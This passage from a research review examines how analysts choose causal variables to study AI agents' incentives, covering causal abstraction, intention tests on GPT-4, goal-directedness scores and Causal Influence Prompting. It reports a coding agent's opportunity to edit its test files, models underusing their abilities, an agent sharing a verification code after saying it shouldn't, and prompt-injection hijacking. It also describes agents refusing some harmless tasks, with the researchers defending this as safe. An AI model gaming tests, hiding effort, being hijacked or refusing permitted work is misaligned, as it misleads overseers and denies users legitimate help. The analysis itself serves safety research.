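| Data | Variance of $x_1$ | Variance of $x_2$ | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Only anger varies more | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Only excitement varies more | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| Only $x_1$ varies more | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Each kind of change leaves a different pattern. If the company knows that the change affected a single hidden variable, it can infer from the second row that this variable raises both scores equally, and so calculate anger as half their sum, up to a choice of units. Researchers call a hidden variable identifiable when the data and assumptions allow only one answer, apart from choices such as units.

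The company needs data from a change that it knows affected only one of the two hidden variables. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident of that without already having some idea of what the variables are.

Some methods instead rely on stronger assumptions about how hidden variables affect ordinary data. Zheng and colleagues describe applying one to a 50-question personality questionnaire with nearly 20,000 complete responses. Its designers wrote ten questions for each of five traits, such as extraversion. The method found hidden variables and placed many questions about the same trait near shared ones, which agrees with the usual theory.

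Zheng and colleagues caution that one of these hidden variables might match a known trait, but it might also mix several groups of questions, reflect people's style of answering, or result from the method's assumptions. They also warn that a software assistant could lower a statistical threshold until a hidden variable appears, so even the number of variables can depend on a setting. This was a favourable case because psychologists had written the questions to measure five particular traits, whereas the transcripts of a coding agent contain no such set of questions.

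### Finding variables inside a network

Unlike psychologists, researchers who study a neural network can record and overwrite its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Causal abstraction uses this ability to test whether a network implements a simpler algorithm with a few named variables. It applies the theory of consistent coarse-graining, with the network as the detailed model and the algorithm as the coarse one.

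Take a network that sees four coloured shapes and has to report whether the two pairs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One hypothesis is that it first works out whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two answers. To test this, a researcher runs the network on two inputs:

- red, red, blue, blue, where both pairs match and the answer is yes;
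- red, green, blue, yellow, where neither pair matches and the answer is also yes.

The researcher then runs the first input again, but replaces the activations that supposedly represent the left pair with those from the second input. If the hypothesis is right, the network now represents a mismatched left pair and a matching right pair, so its answer should change to "no". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps whose result the algorithm predicts correctly.

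A variable rarely corresponds to a single neuron, so researchers look for a mapping that separates the variables before the swap and recombines them afterwards. They usually allow only linear mappings, which build each new quantity as a weighted sum of activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under fairly weak assumptions, one can map any network perfectly to any algorithm.

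One of those assumptions, that different inputs always produce different activations, helps explain why. If it holds, the activations contain all the information in the input. A sufficiently powerful mapping can then compute whether each pair matches, carry out the swap, and choose activations that lead the network to the required answer. The researcher would wrongly credit the network with solving a task that the mapping solved.

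This happened in their experiments. On a pair-matching task of this kind, non-linear mappings reached over 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family on indirect object identification, where a model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to" with the right name. The mappings reached 100 per cent accuracy on randomly initialised models. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained models, which can't do the task.

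This is a strong objection to treating a high score as proof that analysts have found a network's variables. It resembles the earlier worry that an analyst could change the variables until the verdict changed, except that here an optimiser does the searching. Sutter and colleagues also cite Méloux and colleagues' finding that several different algorithms can fit the same network.

Restricting researchers to linear mappings avoids the problem but may miss variables that a network represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, which is some reassurance. The clear non-linear example it mentions comes from small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. Sutter and colleagues cite some of the same research but consider the evidence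 for non-linear representations strong. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as non-linear, since large models have features that need several dimensions but are still linear.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* also frames the dispute as a question of which operations on a network should count as evidence that it implements an algorithm. This framing seems right. A mapping that can solve the task by itself provides little evidence about the network, which is a reason to exclude it whether or not anyone likes the result. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score, so a mapping's complexity does seem to indicate something about what the network has learned. But they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

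### From a network's variables to an incentive diagram

Richens and Everitt discuss an encouraging experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, which later work found to be linear. When the researchers changed this representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training distribution. This is much better evidence than a correlation between activations and board positions, because it shows that the representation guides the model's predictions.

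But the researchers knew what to look for, because the rules of Othello define the squares and what can be on them. Sutter and colleagues also began with an algorithm whose variables they had chosen. Richens and colleagues point out that such methods are at least partly supervised, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the tool that reads it, or in both.

A variable in the world is also different from a network's representation of it. Suppose researchers find activations that represent whether the coding agent's test file is editable. Overwriting them changes how the agent acts but leaves the file the same. The experiment therefore shows whether the agent's decision responds to what it has learned about the file. To establish an instrumental control incentive, an analyst also needs to know whether the agent can change the file and whether the file affects the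 reward, and both are facts about the computer.

Such an experiment could still show whether the finished model makes any use of an opportunity to edit the tests, which a diagram of the training set-up does not show. If swapping in activations from runs with an editable file made the agent start planning to edit tests, that would be good evidence that it uses the opportunity. If the mapping isolated permission, the swap might also be a cleaner test than adding "Do not edit the test files" to the prompt, which changes several things at once.

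None of these methods yet supplies variables that an analyst could use directly in an incentive diagram. The theorems recover probabilities, and in one case arrows, for variables or states that someone has already listed. Causal representation learning can find hidden variables without such a list, but these are unlabeled, and to use them in an incentive diagram, an analyst needs a way to measure and set each one in the world.

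Sparse autoencoders may come closest to finding variables that nobody thought of. They are additional networks that learn to describe activations using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Nobody has to specify the features beforehand. If an analyst noticed that an unfamiliar feature was active whenever an agent was about to contact an outside server, they would have a reason to add that server to the graph. They would then have to check the server's arrows by examining the network connections and the scoring program.

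## Whether experiments with hand-picked variables give stable answers

Researchers can experiment on a trained system without first recovering its variables. They can choose a few variables that seem relevant, change them and see how the system responds. If the answers stayed the same when someone reworded the test or chose another reasonable set of variables, incentive analysts could rely on them.

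### Fixing an outcome and watching the response

*The Reasons that Agents Act* gives a test for intention that requires only a system's behaviour. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so if they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. He therefore intends to get the money, and the damage to the car is a side effect.

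Let $\Gamma(M)$ be the policy an agent adopts in an environment $M$. To test an outcome, the experimenter guarantees it whatever the agent does and checks whether

$$\Gamma(M) \neq \Gamma(M_{\text{outcome guaranteed}}).$$

If the policy changes, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome. Unlike the definition of an instrumental control incentive, this test doesn't require the experimenter to know the agent's utility. The result is guaranteed to match the agent's own reasons only if the agent responds optimally to every change and switches policy only when it gains by switching.

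The researchers demonstrated the test on GPT-4, choosing the outcomes themselves.

| Situation | Outcome they fixed | How GPT-4's reply changed | Their interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a suspected heart attack asks about chewing aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | It recommended aspirin instead of only urging emergency help | It intended the user to seek help |
| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "banana" | It stopped hinting | It intended this |
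| GPT-4 has to make the user say "banana" | The user says "apple" | It kept hinting | It didn't intend "apple" |
| The user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey" | The user says "monkey" | It moved on to hinting at "banana" | It intended "monkey" as a means |

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the evidence consists of example transcripts without sample sizes. Sample sizes matter because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose GPT-4 recommended aspirin in 40 per cent of its replies whether or not an ambulance was coming. A single pair of transcripts would still show the reported switch 24 per cent of the time ($0.6 \times 0.4$).

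The banana result seems the least sensitive to the choice of variables. Anyone can check whether the user said "banana", and the comparison with "apple" shows that GPT-4 didn't stop hinting just because the user had named a fruit.

The aspirin result is harder to interpret. The sentence about the ambulance guarantees that the user gets help, but it also means that a professional will soon take over responsibility for the advice. An experimenter with a variable for responsibility could conclude that GPT-4's goal was for someone else to be responsible. A message saying that a nurse was already with the user but nobody had called an ambulance would help separate the two explanations. The demonstrations don't include such a comparison.

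In another case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, so it hadn't intended to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. One control would be to name the explosive without saying that the user already knew how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, the user's knowledge would not explain the change.

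### When an agent has several reasons

Fixing one outcome at a time can miss an intention. In another of the paper's examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. No single benefit would be enough to make her donate. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5 (these numbers are invented).

| Benefits she gets whether or not she donates | Value of donating | Value of keeping the money | What she does |
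|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 | Donates |
| Helping people | 7 | 4 | Donates |
| Helping people and looking good | 7 | 8 | Keeps the money |

An experimenter who guaranteed only that people would get help would see no change in Alice's behaviour and might conclude that she didn't care about helping them. The formal definition avoids this mistake by using the smallest sets of outcomes that change the agent's behaviour when guaranteed. Any two of the three benefits form such a set, so Alice intended all three. But the experimenter can find such a set only if the list of variables includes at least two of the benefits, and the number of sets grows quickly with the number of outcomes. Ten outcomes have 1,023 non-empty sets.

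The researchers accept this limit when they apply their test to CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Di Langosco and colleagues found that an agent trained on such levels kept running to the end even when they placed the coin directly in front of it. The coin therefore wasn't a sufficient reason for the agent's policy. The researchers say that checking every smallest set containing the coin would be infeasible, so the experiment doesn't show that the coin played no part.

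The test also assumes that the experimenter and the agent divide the world into the same variables. The researchers state this assumption but don't try other sets of variables to see how much the results change.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

To calculate their goal-directedness score, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves each level of success at a goal. They pick whichever of these policies best predicts the agent, and compare its predictions with random guessing. For the mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the calculation is

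$$\big(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2\big) - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

The score depends on which options the experimenter lists. If the mouse can only go towards the cheese or away from it, a mouse that always goes towards it scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the experimenter also lists standing still and turning in a circle, the same behaviour scores $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that larger decision problems allow higher scores, because they offer more opportunity for evidence of a goal. But if the experimenter splits each of the two original moves into a fast and a slow version, and speed doesn't affect success, the score stays at 0.69. So it is reasonable to compare the scores of two agents that have the same list of options, but a score means little without the list.

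The experimenter also has to describe the goal. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese or relief from hunger. They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a goal-directedness score indicates only how well a formal model fits a system.

Experiments can answer part of this objection. If someone replaces the cheese with bread and the mouse still runs towards it, relief from hunger predicts its behaviour better than a desire for cheese. How well a stated model fits a system is also a matter of fact. But two goals that predict the same behaviour in every test will get the same score, even if they would lead to different behaviour in other situations. This is a serious problem for predicting what a language model will do in untested situations.

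Rajcic and Søgaard raise another difficulty, which arises when two mice compete for the cheese. An experimenter can treat the second mouse as part of a random environment or as another decision-maker. Treating it as a decision-maker is more realistic if each mouse's best move depends on the other's, but the calculations can quickly become intractable.

### Whether language models use their abilities

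A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it isn't making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate

$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

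Here $R$ is the return, or total reward, on the task. The "full use" term estimates how well the model would do if it applied all the ability it showed on separate subtasks. A score of 1 means the model made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than choosing at random. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it does badly.

The researchers chose four tasks in a simulated world of blocks, and the subtasks that go with them.

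| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure blocks and build the tallest possible two-block tower | Estimating the height of one block |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | Listing arrangements, judging their heights and picking the best |
| Plan and execute | Work out the two towers, then build them | The abilities for cognitive effort, plus building a specified arrangement |
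| Combined | Do the same without being told the heights | All of the abilities above |

The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the true height. The model can measure a block any number of times. In the plan-and-execute task, the environment has a 20 per cent chance of replacing an action with a random one and a 20 per cent chance of adding a distracting passage from Wikipedia.

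Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs on each task using three, four and five blocks. They also tried reasoning models, but these were difficult to test systematically because they often hallucinated the environment's responses. The results therefore describe a generation of models that newer ones have replaced.

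Most models didn't make full use of their abilities, especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan it.

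This result matters for incentive analysis, which assumes that a system follows an optimal policy. In a diagram of the information-gathering task, the blocks' heights have value of information. An optimal agent would therefore keep measuring as long as another measurement could improve its choice, but most of the models stopped before that point.

The researchers checked several other explanations. Long conversations can make models less accurate, so they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash gathered information better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its abilities should have allowed.

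The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was similar on two other measures: how persistently a model rebuilt a fallen tower, and how many measurements it took when estimating one block's height. There were exceptions, including the Gemini models on the fallen tower. This consistency is the best evidence of stability in the experiments discussed here, and it suggests that the scores reflect something about the models and not only about one task.

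But it doesn't show that the scores would be stable under a different choice of subtasks. With four blocks, a random pair averages 15 cm in total height and the tallest pair averages 17 cm. Suppose a model builds towers averaging 16.2 cm. With invented estimates of what it could have achieved, its score would vary as follows.

| How the researchers test the model's ability | Estimated height with full use of ability | Goal-directedness |
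|---|---|---|
| Estimate one block's height | 16.8 cm | 0.67 |
| Decide which of two blocks is taller | 16.5 cm | 0.80 |
| Rank all four blocks | 16.2 cm | 1.00 |

All three subtasks seem reasonable, but the model appears to underuse its abilities in the first two cases and use them fully in the last. Everitt and colleagues recognise that a task can be broken down in several ways and that a perfect score on one breakdown doesn't establish full goal-directedness. They varied the tasks but didn't compare different breakdowns of the same task. They leave a larger study, ideally with hundreds of tasks across tens of domains, to future work.

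The answer also depends on the choice of utility. The researchers scored models only on the goal in the prompt, but they note that developers may also have trained the models to be brief or to finish quickly. A model that balances accuracy against brevity could stop measuring early and still be pursuing its combined goal well.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) first tested an agent's capabilities, then altered its surroundings in controlled ways. The agent's behaviour held up when a task was transformed without being made harder, and when the agent had to pursue instrumental goals. However, it was sensitive to cues that looked like goals but had nothing to do with the task. An analyst who listed only the variables relevant to the task would have left those cues out, even though they affected the agent's decisions.

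### Diagrams that an agent writes for itself

In Causal Influence Prompting, a language model chooses the variables. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* describes a version in which a model reads the user's instruction and the list of available actions, then builds a causal influence diagram by calling functions based on the PyCID library. A checking function looks for structural errors such as loops and disconnected parts. The agent receives the diagram as text, finds the node that matches its current stage, and considers the consequences of its options before acting. After each step, the model can add or revise nodes and arrows based on what has happened.

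The researchers limit the model's choice by specifying in the prompt that utility nodes represent what the agent aims to optimise and fall into two categories, helpfulness and safety.

The method was tested on three benchmarks. MobileSafetyBench has an agent operate a simulated phone, RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases of risky code, and AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. On RedCode-Exec, all four models refused most often when they used diagrams.

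| Model | Refusals with a basic prompt | Refusals with a safety prompt | Refusals with a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

For GPT-4o, harmful code achieved its purpose in 54.2 per cent of cases with the safety prompt and 41.8 per cent with a diagram. The model's refusal rate was 54 percentage points higher with the diagram than with the safety prompt on high-risk phone tasks, and 13 points higher on AgentHarm.

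The method also made each action about three times as expensive. On harmless phone tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14 per cent fewer than with the other prompts, mainly because they asked for consent before reading text messages. Performance on AgentHarm's harmless tasks also fell. Some of those tasks, such as buying distilled water on the dark web, closely resemble harmful ones, and the researchers argue that refusing them is consistent with safe behaviour.

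An ablation, in which researchers remove part of a method to see what it contributes, gives some evidence about whether the variables matter. Here the researchers kept the initial diagram fixed throughout the task.

| Benchmark | Refusals with a fixed diagram | Refusals with a revised diagram |
|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | 37.1% | 80.0% |
| RedCode-Exec | 46.4% | 46.9% |
| AgentHarm | 85.2% | 86.9% |

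The researchers explain that the dangers in RedCode-Exec and AgentHarm are mostly visible in the initial instruction, while some dangers in the phone tasks appear only later. In one phone task, a user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion in a text message. The initial diagram doesn't include theft, but when the agent opens the conversation, it finds the user and the friend planning a theft. The revised diagram includes this risk, and the agent refuses.

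Changing the variables can therefore change the result a great deal. But the revision step adds variables and also prompts the model to describe any risks in what it has just seen. The agent might have refused as often given only that description and no diagram.

### Whether such a diagram is evidence about incentives

A diagram written this way is poor evidence about the agent's incentives. The prompt calls for including safety among the utilities if it is relevant, whether or not training rewarded the agent for safety. The method never applies the path test to the diagram and only includes it in the agent's instructions.

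When GPT-4o-mini wrote the diagrams for GPT-4o on RedCode-Exec, the refusal rate stayed at 47 per cent and the cost per action halved, so the benefit of the diagrams doesn't depend on the agent having special insight into its own goals. A model's account of what it ought to care about can also differ from what it does. In one example, a user asked an agent with a safety prompt to share the latest message, which contained a verification code. The agent replied that it shouldn't share sensitive information, and then shared the message anyway.

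Attackers can also influence the diagram. MobileSafetyBench includes 10 tasks in which a message or post contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. With diagrams, GPT-4o avoided being hijacked in 7 tasks, up from 1 with the safety prompt, but Gemini 1.5 Pro avoided it in only 1, and Qwen2.5-72B stayed at 3. The researchers found that Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes in response to the malicious instructions. Adding these nodes changes the diagram without changing what the agent's training rewarded.

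The objection by Zheng and colleagues to arrows supplied by a language model also applies here, but the diagrams can still be useful as prompts. A model may have already learned that sharing a verification code is dangerous, and an arrow from "share message" to "privacy violation" may help it apply that knowledge at the right moment.

It isn't clear how much the arrows contribute. The diagrams outperformed prompts that already asked for caution, so a general reminder to be safe doesn't explain the whole gain. But the main ablations don't separate the effect of the causal structure from the effect of listing specific risks. Researchers could test this by giving the agent the same nodes with no arrows, or with the arrows shuffled. If it refused just as often, the improvement would come from the list rather than from causal reasoning.

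### Comparing diagrams of the same system

For the GPT-4o-mini result, the researchers compared refusal and attack rates, not the diagrams' nodes and arrows, so the result doesn't show that two models draw similar diagrams. Two quite different diagrams could both lead an agent to reject a dangerous script.

Analysts may be able to avoid some disagreements. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding which parts of a causal graph should affect utility directly, and an algorithm that uses the rule to construct influence diagrams. For example, a patient's risk factors may affect the value of taking an antibiotic only because they make an adverse reaction more likely. Once the analyst has accounted for whether a reaction will occur, the risk factors make no further difference to the drug's value. Two analysts with the same causal graph could use the rule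 to settle disagreements about utility, but they would still have to agree on the variables, because Vassend typically starts from those that someone already considers relevant. He also requires the graph to include every shared effect of any two variables, and an analyst may not know all of these effects.

No experiment described here had several people or models diagram the same system independently and then compared the conclusions. The MONA paper checked a diagram's prediction against trained models, but the same researchers had designed the method and drawn the diagram.

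The missing experiment could train a small coding agent in two set-ups, one where it can edit the test files and one where it can't. Several people and several language models would receive the same reward code, file permissions and description of the training data. Each would draw a diagram without seeing the others, and record how to measure and set every variable. The organisers could then match variables by those instructions instead of by name, and check whether the diagrams had the same decision and utility and ruled out the same incentives. If only one diagram included a variable, the organisers could add it to the others and check whether that changed which incentives were ruled out.

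Researchers would also need to train the agents and test the diagrams' predictions. For each variable, they could change its effect on the reward, retrain the agent and see whether its behavior changed, using many runs and several wordings of the task. The most informative tests would be of incentives that a diagram had ruled out, since an incentive marked "possible" may or may not appear. A failed prediction wouldn't always mean that the diagram was wrong, because an agent can learn a goal that its training didn't reward. To find out whether the diagrams were worth the effort, researchers could give the same documents to another group of reviewers and ask them to list the likely incentives in plain English.
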